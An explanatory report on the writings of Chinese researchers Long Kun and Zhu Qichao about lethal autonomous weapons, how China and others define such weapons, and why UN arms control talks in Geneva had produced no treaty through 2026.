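# Long Kun and Zhu Qichao on lethal autonomous weapons systems and their global governance

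## The authors, their papers and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets, and kill, without human intervention. Governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree about how narrowly to define them. Long Kun and Zhu Qichao are Chinese researchers who have written about these weapons and attempts to control them, sometimes together and sometimes with other colleagues. In 2019 both were at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is part of the Chinese armed forces.

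The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. A crew launches it toward an area where enemy radars may be operating. The drone circles there, searches for radar signals and dives onto a transmitter that matches its programming. Nobody chooses or approves the particular radar. Zhu and Long (2019), in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), follow the American analyst Paul Scharre in classing the Harpy as fully autonomous. It would also count as an autonomous weapon under the broad definition in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a statement of its views for one of the Geneva meetings. That definition deliberately includes some weapons already in service.

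### Two researchers at a military university

In 2019 Zhu headed NUDT's institute for national security and military strategy and was a research fellow at the university's National Defense Science and Technology Strategy Research Think Tank. Long was a master's student in the college of arts and sciences and an intern researcher at the same think tank.

Zhu signed *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025) as the think tank's director. The article covers much more than weapons, including intelligence analysis, border surveillance and the protection of power grids and other infrastructure. Zhu wants China to build an AI industry that does not depend on foreign chips and software, and to apply AI across its security system. He also wants China to work through the UN to control the military use of AI, and to hold bilateral talks with the United States and Europe as a buffer against risk. He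 does not treat these aims as conflicting.

Long also seems to have kept working on military AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, cites a 2021 paper by "Li, W. and Long, K." on the opportunities and challenges AI brings to military security. The name fits Long Kun but could be someone else's. The study cites the paper as an example of the view that AI will bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

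### The papers and who signed them

Five works matter here.

| Year | Work | Signed by | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Article on "algorithmic warfare" | Long and Zhu | National Defense Technology (国防科技) |
| 2019 | Chinese translation of Scharre's *Army of None* | Zhu, Wang Shu and Long | World Affairs Press, Beijing |
| 2019 | The 2019 review, on the same book | Zhu and Long | China International Strategy Review (Chinese edition), second volume of 2019 |
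| 2019 | The 2019 survey, on the arms control debate in Geneva | Xu Nengwu and Long | Journal of International Security Studies (国际安全研究), no. 5 |
| 2020 | The 2020 article, on the difficulties of LAWS arms control and ways forward | Long and Xu | Global Review (国际展望), no. 2 |

Zhu is credited on the 2017 article, the translation and the 2019 review, but not on the 2019 survey or the 2020 article, so the views in those two can't be attributed to him. The 2019 review is the only known paper specifically on autonomous weapons that lists both Long and Zhu as authors.

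A footnote in Zhu and Long's review could lead readers to think that both of them wrote the 2019 survey. It refers readers who want to know more about the Geneva talks to the survey, which it describes as a paper by 笔者, "the present writer", a Chinese word that can mean one person or two. Only Long's name is on both papers.

In the 2017 article, Long and Zhu set out to explain "algorithmic warfare", then a new phrase, and its likely effects to Chinese readers. The US Department of Defense had just created a team for algorithmic warfare, whose first job was to have software sort through drone video. Zhu continues with the subject in the 2025 article, where he treats algorithms themselves as a new type of weapon system and dates the change to the Pentagon's adoption of the phrase.

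Zhu, Wang and Long then translated *Army of None*, in which Scharre asks whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. Scharre served as a US Army Ranger before moving to the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Zhu and Long went on to write a fifteen-page review of the book, citing their own translation throughout. As its translators, they were less detached than other readers, which may explain some of the review's warmth.

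Most of the review sets out Scharre's arguments, which a reader has to keep apart from the reviewers' own opinions, as in the pages on strategic stability. Strategists coined that term for nuclear weapons, to describe a situation in which nobody has good reason to start a war. Scharre argues that fully autonomous weapons could help stability because they need no radio link, so an enemy gains less by attacking communications satellites at the outset. They could also harm it, because leaders who cannot reach their weapons cannot call them off. He gives the example of the battle of New Orleans, at the end of the War of 1812, which the two armies fought because news of the peace had not reached them. He also raises a stranger possibility, the "mad robot theory", that leaders become more careful because they cannot predict what the machines will do. Zhu and Long themselves conclude only that the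 technology is changing fast and that nobody can yet tell whether autonomous weapons will strengthen stability or undermine it.

The reviewers commit themselves a little further on ethics, which they call the finest part of the book. They agree with Scharre that moral judgement rooted in empathy is an essential difference between people and machines. His example is a small girl who scouted for Taliban fighters, whom a soldier may pity but a machine would simply shoot. They also set out the opposing case, that a machine will not torture prisoners or take revenge and may hit its target more precisely than a frightened soldier would. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that killing by algorithm violates human dignity however many lives it saves. The reviewers report Scharre's reply without taking a side. He argues that deaths in war have never been dignified, including those from a machine gun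 in human hands.

Zhu and Long express their own views most clearly in a sentence on the laws of war and in the criticism at the end. In the first, they write that giving machines complete power over life and death would undoubtedly amount to letting war escape the control of law. In the second, they complain that Scharre lists four options for arms control without developing any of them, and that he predicts a long-run shift of power toward weaker states without explaining how it would happen. They also find an American bias in the book, because Scharre calls Syria and Iraq "rogue states", uses the Japanese name for the Diaoyu Islands, and singles out Russia and China for blame in his afterword.

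Long wrote two articles with Xu Nengwu, both on arms control. Xu had already published a paper on the subject with Ge Hongchang in Contemporary International Relations in 2018, which Zhu and Long list among the representative works in the field. The 2019 survey describes the positions that states had taken in Geneva. In the 2020 article, Long and Xu ask why arms control for LAWS is so difficult and what China and others might do about it.

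### Whether the papers speak for the state

NUDT is part of the Chinese military. Xi Congcong (2026), in *国防科技大学校长调整* ("Change of president at NUDT"), a report for China Youth Daily, describes how the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, rebuilt the university in 2017 by merging several military colleges. The commission placed it directly under its own leadership, and the university's president is a major general. Zhu and Long therefore worked for the organisation that would one day use these weapons. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, reported significant investment by the Chinese military and defence industry in robotics, swarms and machine learning.

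The 2020 article has a closer official tie, since it came out of a project of the Office for International Military Cooperation, the part of the Central Military Commission that handles relations with foreign armed forces. This is good evidence that the officials in charge of military diplomacy took an interest in LAWS arms control, and it suggests that Long and Xu could expect some of them to read the article. It is not evidence that the office endorsed the article or that Chinese diplomats acted on it, because Chinese scholars routinely name the project behind an article, much as Western scholars name a grant. The tie does not extend to Zhu, who did not co-write the article.

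*The US Factor* notes that articles by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics give some insight into the military's official stance but are not statements of it. The study's sample consists of articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their Chinese titles. These overwhelmingly urge China to adopt AI quickly, and warnings are rare. The 2019 review and the 2019 survey have neither word in their titles, so they fall outside the sample. They are part of a separate discussion among people who follow arms control, and their concerns are not typical of Chinese military writing on AI.

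A better source for China's official position is the short document it submitted to the Geneva talks in April 2018, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7 (the 2018 position paper). Where Long, Xu or Zhu agree with that document, they are at least close to the state's line, but anything they add to it is their own view.

### The CCW and the Group of Governmental Experts

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. As Sauer explains in *Stepping back from the brink*, the treaty is meant to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately.

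The convention's rules on weapons are in separate protocols, of which there are five so far. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and it is bound only by those it accepts. If the members agreed on rules for LAWS, they could add them as a sixth protocol. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for supporters of a sixth protocol, because states agreed on it before armies had begun to use the weapon in battle.

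The CCW's members decide by consensus, which means that they adopt a text only if no state formally objects. A government may dislike a text and keep quiet, but any single government can block a decision, however large the majority in favour. Mei Ching Liu (2025), writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, examines what this means for LAWS. If the experts fail to agree, a delegation can still bring its own draft to the convention's review conference, which usually meets every five years. The conference also works by consensus, so the draft would probably fail there too. Still, the rule gives military powers less reason to stay away from the forum, because nobody can outvote them there.

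Autonomous weapons came onto the UN's arms control agenda around 2013. CCW members held three informal meetings of experts on them between 2014 and 2016, and *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) already described the convention as the main venue of the debate. In December 2016 the members created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began its sessions in 2017. Some writers therefore date the group from 2016 and others from 2017.

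National delegations negotiate in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), though its name may suggest a panel of independent specialists. Groups such as the Red Cross, universities and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots take part but have no say in the decisions. Zhu and Long put the participants at nearly a hundred countries, research institutions and non-governmental organisations, and judged in 2019 that the talks had produced nothing of substance.

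By the end of that year, the talks had produced eleven guiding principles. States agreed on ten of them in 2018 and added one, on the interaction between humans and machines, in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies fully to LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, since nobody can pass accountability to a machine. States should review new weapons for their legality, guard against terrorists acquiring them, and avoid talking about machines as if they were people. Other principles protect the peaceful use of the technology and affirm that the CCW is a suitable place for the discussion. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, highlights the idea that human control might enter at different stages of a weapon's life, from design to use. That idea gave delegations something to discuss besides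 the meaning of "autonomous".

The principles are not law, ban no weapon and don't specify how much control a human must keep. In November 2019 the members decided to continue the talks, and Sauer points out that this was the first time they had instructed the GGE to produce a specific outcome. They renewed its mandate in 2023, asking for elements for a possible future agreement. Since July 2024 the chair has circulated a draft of those elements, which delegates call the "rolling text". Liu gives the deadline as the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in 2026.

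## What counts as an autonomous weapon, for the authors and for China

Zhu and Long begin their 2019 review with the problem that people who argue about autonomous weapons often mean different things by the term. For some people, artificial intelligence means the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, and for others it means the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Some think an autonomous machine must have a soul or have become conscious, while others see autonomy as an advanced form of automation. Scharre calls a machine autonomous if it can carry out a particular task by itself, which requires no soul or free will. The Roomba meets this definition, so calling a machine autonomous does not establish whether it is dangerous.

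### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre considers three dimensions: the task people give the machine, the human's place in its decisions, and how sophisticated the machine is. Zhu and Long set them out in the review, and Long and Xu adopted them in the 2020 article.

The task matters because a machine can be autonomous at one thing and not at another. Some cars, for example, brake by themselves in an emergency but leave the rest of the driving to a person. Tasks also differ in importance, complexity and risk, so a drone that picks its own target worries many more people than one that finds its own way home.

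Scharre describes the human's place using a model of combat from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd held that each side in a fight repeats a loop of observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting, and that the side that completes the loop faster and more accurately is more likely to win. In a semi-autonomous system, the human is "in the loop" because the machine does part of the job, then stops and waits for an instruction. In a supervised system, the machine completes the loop by itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Scharre's example is Aegis, a combat system on American warships. In a fully autonomous system, such as the Harpy, the human is "out of the loop".

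Thermostats show how machines differ in sophistication. An old one is automatic because it reacts when the temperature crosses a threshold, while a modern programmable one is automated because it follows rules and weighs several inputs. Scharre reserves "autonomous" for machines like the driverless car, which takes a destination from its passenger and works out the rest in ways the passenger can't easily follow. More complex systems are harder for users to predict.

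A weapon can score high on one dimension of autonomy and low on another. The Harpy operates without human involvement after launch, but it works by comparing radar signals with its programming, which makes it more like a programmable thermostat than a driverless car. A definition of "autonomous weapon" that covers only sophisticated machines would exclude it.

Zhu and Long admire this framework, especially the part about the loop, but they apply it inconsistently. They report Scharre's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that searches for a target, decides to attack it and attacks it, all on its own. They then divide autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous ones, but a semi-autonomous weapon waits for a human, so it does not meet the definition. This inconsistency does little harm in a book review, but a treaty that repeated it could cover ordinary precision-guided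 munitions, which the reviewers themselves class as semi-autonomous.

Long and Xu also want finer gradations, and in the 2020 article they recommend a ten-level scale of drone autonomy. Negotiators could use such a scale to set a limit on autonomy, but it would be less useful for deciding what people must still do themselves, because a grade for the whole aircraft does not show which of its functions run without them. The Red Cross had already suggested in 2016 that states look at the human role in targeting rather than a weapon's technical "level of autonomy".

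### The Red Cross definition and a narrower one

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A weapon can meet this definition even if it cannot learn and humans can recall it. The definition includes systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, torpedoes that lie still underwater for long periods before attacking, and loitering munitions, which circle over a wide area in search of a target.

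The organisation chose a broad definition for two reasons. If the definition includes weapons already in service, diplomats can learn from how armies control them, for instance by limiting their targets or the area and time in which they operate. Many experts had also stressed that no clear technical line separates "highly automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, and that both raise the same central legal and ethical questions.

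Long and Xu praise this definition in the 2020 article, but they advise China to defend a much narrower one. Under it, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, and leave no way to stop the attack. They argue that a narrow definition is more feasible and serves China's own interest.

They are less inconsistent than they seem, because the two definitions serve different purposes. The Red Cross offered its own as a starting point for discussion and did not propose to ban everything it covered. It preferred that states work out how much human control law and ethics require, and set limits on that basis. Long and Xu were thinking about a definition for arms control, where some army may have to give up any weapon the definition covers. It's reasonable to prefer the broad definition for studying these weapons and a narrower one for a treaty. The appeal to China's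 interest is weaker, since it gives other countries no reason to agree.

None of this advice is Zhu's, and the 2019 review contains no recommendation on how narrowly a treaty should define LAWS.

### China's papers of 2016 and 2018

In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China called a definition of these weapons the precondition for discussing anything else, but did not yet supply one. It asked states to settle the levels of autonomy and their criteria, the differences between automation, autonomy and remote control, and the role of the human. It wanted that role strictly defined and rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase favoured by campaigners, as too vague.

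China also listed its worries about LAWS. It doubted that these weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought them incapable of proportionate decisions, and expected them to make war cheaper and more frequent. It also said they would suit missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. China was describing weapons that might be used in battle, which is hard to reconcile with the definition it proposed sixteen months later.

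That definition is in the 2018 position paper. It has five characteristics, which Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, sets out, and for which *China's position on autonomous weapons* supplies the wording on lethality:

- **Lethality:** the weapon has "sufficient payload (charge) for it to be lethal".
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
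- **Impossibility of termination:** "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- **Indiscriminate effect:** the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** by interacting with its environment, the device can "learn autonomously" and expand its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

Long and Xu cite this paper but keep only lethality, autonomy and the impossibility of termination, dropping indiscriminate effect and evolution. Each condition excludes some weapons, so their definition covers more weapons than one with all five conditions. They were therefore recommending a definition narrower than the Red Cross's but appreciably wider than their own government's.

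Long and Zhu's other advice on definitions stays close to China's official position. They endorse China's decisions to put the definition first in 2016 and to choose a narrow one in 2018. Their additions mostly address questions that China had left open. They use a ten-level scale to measure autonomy, and Scharre's examples of thermostats and a driverless car to distinguish automation from autonomy. They use the decision loop to describe the human role more strictly than "meaningful human control" does. They also give China's own interest as a reason, which the delegation had not done in 2016.

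The Chinese military has used a looser concept. Kania quotes its dictionary of military terms, which in 2011 defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition includes weapons that distinguish their targets, which the 2018 position paper excludes from LAWS. But the dictionary entry is old and defines a different term, so it does not prove that the diplomats were disingenuous.

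### A radar-hunting drone as a test

A loitering munition like the Harpy shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose an army has two versions, both of which select which radar to attack. An operator monitors the first version in flight and can send an abort command, but nobody can call back the second after launch.

| Definition | With an abort command | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre's, based on the decision loop | Autonomous weapon, supervised | Autonomous weapon, fully autonomous |
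| Red Cross, 2016 | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| Three conditions, 2020 article | Not LAWS | LAWS |
| Five characteristics, 2018 position paper | Not LAWS | Not LAWS |

Under the Red Cross's definition, the munition is an autonomous weapon with or without the abort command, because it still selects and attacks the radar by itself. The command lowers the risk, which affects whether an army can use the munition lawfully. For Long and Xu, whether the munition counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the command. Under China's definition, it doesn't count in either case, because it attacks only certain radars and learns nothing on the way. Kania likewise concludes that China's definition excludes any weapon that can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones or has a failsafe that shuts it down.

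The table depends on two readings of the Chinese wording. The munition is aimed at equipment, but it counts as lethal here because China defines lethality by the payload, and a warhead that destroys a radar can kill the people beside it. "The entire process of executing a task" is harder to interpret. If the task starts at launch, no human takes part in it. If it also includes choosing the area and programming the munition, humans are always involved, so even the version that nobody can call back would fall outside Long and Xu's definition. The Red Cross avoids this difficulty by treating development, deployment and operation as separate stages and asking whether control in the earlier stages can make up for little or no control in the last.

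The abort command also raises a practical problem because it usually needs a radio link. Zhu and Long list the ability to fight without communications among the main military attractions of autonomy, because jamming the link disables a remotely controlled weapon but not an autonomous one. So the abort command is most likely to fail when a commander has most reason to use the munition. If a treaty covered only weapons that nobody can stop, its drafters would have to decide whether a weapon counts when its abort command is jammed.

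### Whether a narrow ban is worth having

Critics object that the five characteristics together describe almost nothing that anyone would build. A general would have little obvious use for a weapon that kills regardless of target, cannot be stopped and changes itself in ways nobody expects. Kania thinks the Chinese military is especially unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture is centralised and it hesitates to give even its own people much freedom. China would therefore give up very little under a ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Kania worries more that the ban would implicitly legitimise everything outside it, including fully autonomous weapons that lack one of the five.

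In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article for a West Point website on the law of war, Gerald Mako (2026) points out that weapons outside the definition could still break the law. They might fail to tell civilians from combatants, or to weigh civilian harm against military gain, particularly in cluttered surroundings. The condition of indiscriminate effect makes this worse, because international humanitarian law already forbids attacks that ignore the difference between civilians and combatants. A ban limited to weapons that kill regardless of target would therefore mostly prohibit what is already illegal.

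*China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the official definition "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is. The best defence of a narrow definition is Long and Xu's argument that it is more feasible. The CCW works by consensus, and disagreement over definitions is already one of the things holding up the talks. In 2018, by Kania's count, the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had all rejected proposals for a ban. Any of them could block a treaty, and they would have more reason to do so if it covered missile defences they already rely on than if it covered only weapons they do not want.

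This is a good argument for a narrow definition, but it does not justify all five characteristics. An early ban is worth having if it stops a weapon that somebody would otherwise build, and a ban based on the official definition would probably stop none. One based on Long and Xu's definition would have a small effect, since an army that wanted a radar-hunting munition would have to give it a means of recall. Their definition looks like the better compromise, though nothing shows that the military powers would accept even that.

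### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five characteristics but gave them a different role. China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. A weapon is unacceptable if it has all five characteristics, which are worded almost as they were in 2018. China suggested modelling the ban on the protocol on blinding lasers. It also described the list as "not limited to" these five, so other states could propose more conditions, each of which would narrow the ban further.

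Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they are always under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with international humanitarian law. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating them.

This was an improvement on 2018, when China offered only a definition, and a weapon that lacked one characteristic was not LAWS. China now set requirements for such a weapon. The radar-hunting munition with an abort command could be acceptable if its users obey the law. The version without one fits neither category. It neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves, so it isn't unacceptable, but it can't be acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon. Long and Xu's three conditions would cover it, but Chinese diplomats had not adopted that shorter list from the 2020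 article.

China defended its caution by pointing to the "killing chain", the steps from observation to attack. It argued that a weapon may be autonomous at some of these steps without having indiscriminate effects, and that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in killing. It added that a general ban might weaken countries' legitimate defences. As in 2016, China wanted the experts to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, and it now also asked them to separate weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. It encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which are needed because the paper offers no test for whether a machine has learned more than its makers expected.

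China had not changed its definition by early 2026. Mako found that China's contributions to the GGE still required a weapon to show all five traits through the 2025 sessions, and found no new working papers or change of rhetoric in the group's consultations since then. Mako describes China's position as "meaningful human control", but China rejected that phrase in 2016, and its 2022 paper uses only "human control".

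In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement to the UN supporting a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on "working characterisations" of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW the following month, backs further talks and offers no new definition.

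## Why the Geneva talks have not produced a treaty

By the end of 2019, states had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than five years and had agreed on eleven non-binding principles. Long and Xu examined the debate in the 2019 survey and the obstacles it faced in the 2020 article. For Zhu's views on the subject, this report has to rely on the 2019 review.

### The debate in 2019 and four forecasts

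Xu and Long sort the GGE's debate into technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Judging by the eleven principles, states had made the most progress on the legal questions, though they still disagreed about whether existing law was enough. On the technical questions, they had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The principles barely address ethics and don't settle whether a machine may ever decide to kill someone. They also don't require any army to give up a military advantage.

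Zhu and Long also wrote that states had reached a basic consensus on keeping necessary human intervention. States could easily agree on this because each could decide for itself how much intervention was necessary.

Xu and Long also made four forecasts, which roughly match their four groups of questions. They expected a working definition, ethics built into the weapons, legal review of weapons, and a declaration or legal text that would suspend deployment.

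Legal review was the safest forecast, since the principles already called for it. A working definition has been slower, and China was still asking for one in October 2025. Building ethics into a weapon is harder. Scharre discusses an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from making an unlawful attack. It would have to weigh the value of a target against the civilians nearby, and Zhu and Long report that AI could not yet do that kind of moral reasoning. The boldest forecast was the suspension of deployment, and seven years later states have agreed on nothing similar.

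### The obstacles in the 2020 article

Long and Xu blame the lack of a shared definition, unequal political will, military temptation, and the problems of distinction, accountability and verification.

Without a definition, a government can't tell what it would be giving up by signing a treaty. The lack of a definition also helps governments that don't want a treaty, because they can keep asking for clearer terms without openly opposing one.

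Long and Xu show how political will varied by counting 29 states in favour of a ban and 12 against a treaty by August 2019. Most states were in neither group. Edwards (2026) gives newer figures from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in the Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. By November 2026 the group counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The figures for supporters aren't strictly comparable, because a state can want binding rules without wanting a ban. But the number of opponents has hardly changed in seven years, and because the talks work by consensus, any one of them can block a treaty.

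Distinction is the legal duty to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets. In the review, Zhu and Long follow Scharre in thinking that image recognition gives machines some advantage with objects, but only with "cooperative" targets, such as a radar identifiable by its signal. People are much harder to identify, because a battlefield may contain soldiers, police, insurgents and civilians, and trained professionals struggle to tell them apart. The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight on, and a robot can't recognise a faked surrender or a faked wound.

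Accountability is difficult because a machine may kill civilians without anyone having intended it. The principle that humans remain responsible doesn't specify whether responsibility lies with the commander, the operator or the programmer. Scharre worries that if nobody is held responsible for a death, killing will become more casual.

These two problems are mainly reasons for wanting rules. They delay a treaty only because states disagree about whether better technology or existing law will solve them. The difficulty of verification is a more direct obstacle. A government that cannot check what its rivals are doing has good reason not to disarm, and a weapon's autonomy is mostly in its software. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a missile waits for a human's approval. Scharre adds that anyone can copy software for free and send it across a border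 instantly, and that high school students can already build robots.

### Why armies want autonomy

Long and Xu's "military temptation" is easier to understand from the 2019 review, in which Zhu and Long list three advantages of autonomous weapons.

First, autonomous weapons need fewer staff. An American Predator drone has no one on board, but dozens of people operate it and analyse its data. A drone that did more of this work itself would save much of that labour.

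Autonomous weapons also react faster. The US military hopes to cut Boyd's decision loop to microseconds or even nanoseconds. Speed matters most in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires so many missiles at once that a human crew cannot deal with them.

Finally, they can go on fighting when an enemy jams the radio link.

Human control is hard to negotiate because the three advantages of autonomous weapons (saving staff, reacting in microseconds and working under jamming) all come from taking people out of the process. An army could still save staff by having one operator supervise several drones. But a weapon can't react in microseconds if it has to wait for an officer, or work under jamming if it needs a radio signal for permission.

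The reviewers also describe the dangers clearly. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a friendly Tornado aircraft after mistaking it for a missile, which Scharre blames on too much trust in the system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. Scharre thinks that crew trusted its automation too little. He also fears a "flash war", similar to the share price crashes that trading algorithms have caused before anyone could react. A flash war is most likely on computer networks, because attacks there take microseconds.

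Governments are tempted to develop these weapons despite the dangers. Each fears that a rival will develop them first, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would be safer going slowly.

### Would the weapons make war more likely?

Strategists distinguish first-strike stability from crisis stability. First-strike stability exists when neither side dares to attack because it could not destroy the other's means of retaliation. Crisis stability exists when two sides close to war can still step back.

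Some scholars think drone swarms would undermine first-strike stability by favouring the attacker. Scharre replies that the defender may have swarms too, in which case the balance need not change. He is more worried about crises. Leaders can't recall weapons that have no radio link, and because machines speed up the fighting, leaders have less time to think and may escalate in haste.

According to his "mad robot theory", by contrast, the unpredictability of autonomous weapons can deter provocation. A leader who faces human opponents can often guess how far it is safe to push them. If autonomous weapons guard a border, neither government knows how they will respond to a patrol that strays too close, or whether their response will start a war that neither government chose. Both governments therefore have reason to keep their patrols away.

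Once a crisis has begun, the same unpredictability becomes dangerous. A machine doesn't understand what the leaders on either side intend, and it has no empathy to help it guess. Scharre borrows Khrushchev's image, from a letter to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, of two men pulling on a knotted rope until neither can untie it. The theory is also weak because it needs leaders to believe that the weapons are unpredictable, and a general who believed this of his own weapons would have little reason to deploy them.

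This is Scharre's argument, and Zhu and Long leave open whether autonomous weapons threaten strategic stability. Their caution is sensible, but it weakens the case for a treaty. Scharre finds that successful arms controls were usually motivated either by suffering out of proportion to the weapon's military use, as with landmines and cluster munitions, or by a threat to strategic stability, as with nuclear and chemical weapons. If nobody knows whether autonomous weapons threaten stability, supporters of a treaty have to rely on the humanitarian case.

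### The great-power claim and the complaints about Scharre

Long and Xu maintain that arms control succeeds only when great powers lead it. According to the review, Scharre makes a milder version of this claim to explain the slow progress in Geneva. He argues that major military powers had led most of the successful bans in history, but that non-governmental organisations rather than states were driving this campaign, and no major military power had joined them.

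The difference between "most" and "only" matters. Scharre counts the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as successes, although the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Long and Xu could answer that a ban without the largest armies isn't a success. That standard is reasonable, but it comes close to making their claim true by definition.

In their review, Zhu and Long also criticize Scharre's four options for arms control as underdeveloped: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a code of conduct, and a general principle about the role of human judgement in war. The complaint is fair, since the options take up about seven pages of a book of more than four hundred. But Zhu and Long don't develop any of the four either, or say which they prefer.

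Zhu and Long's objection to Scharre's American outlook is less consistent. A page before making it, they praise him for looking beyond the American point of view and caring about humanity as a whole. Some of what offends them has little to do with weapons, such as his remarks in the afterword about Russian disinformation and Chinese surveillance. The phrase "rogue states" is more relevant, because Scharre uses it in arguing that the most brutal regimes would ignore an arms control agreement and leave everyone else exposed. Zhu and Long reject the label without answering the argument, although cheating is a problem for any treaty, regardless of what the violators are called.

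### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The events of 2026 test these explanations. Since 2023 the GGE had been working on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growing support for the GGE's draft. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

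The group adopted its report in September 2026. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, calls the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Still, the report contained an agreed set of elements. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning these elements into a protocol, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027. The later *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador, with 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

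The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. By its midpoint, 98 states had backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the Peruvian proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they haven't agreed on. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what the term meant.

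Supporters of a treaty made concessions through the night. They gave up the protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force still undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

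States agreed to draft an instrument, by consensus, by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed it as a significant step forward, though a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. The new wording goes slightly further than that of 2023, since states are now to draft an instrument and not just its elements, but they have made no progress since then on whether the result will be binding.

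### What China did

*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, lists China with Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO states as expressing support for a protocol or willingness to accept one. In some cases this can't have meant much, because the same summary names the United Kingdom, France and Germany among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

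China's willingness is consistent with its 2022 proposal for a ban and its conditional support in 2025 for a binding agreement. China also risked little by being willing, because a protocol that used its narrow definition would barely restrict its armed forces, and one that used a broader definition would still need its consent. Bot Mutiny does not report which definition China wanted in November or mention any Chinese effort to persuade Russia. None of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty was a great power.

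Bot Mutiny also reports that the United States said Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. The US delegation was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

### Great powers or the consensus rule

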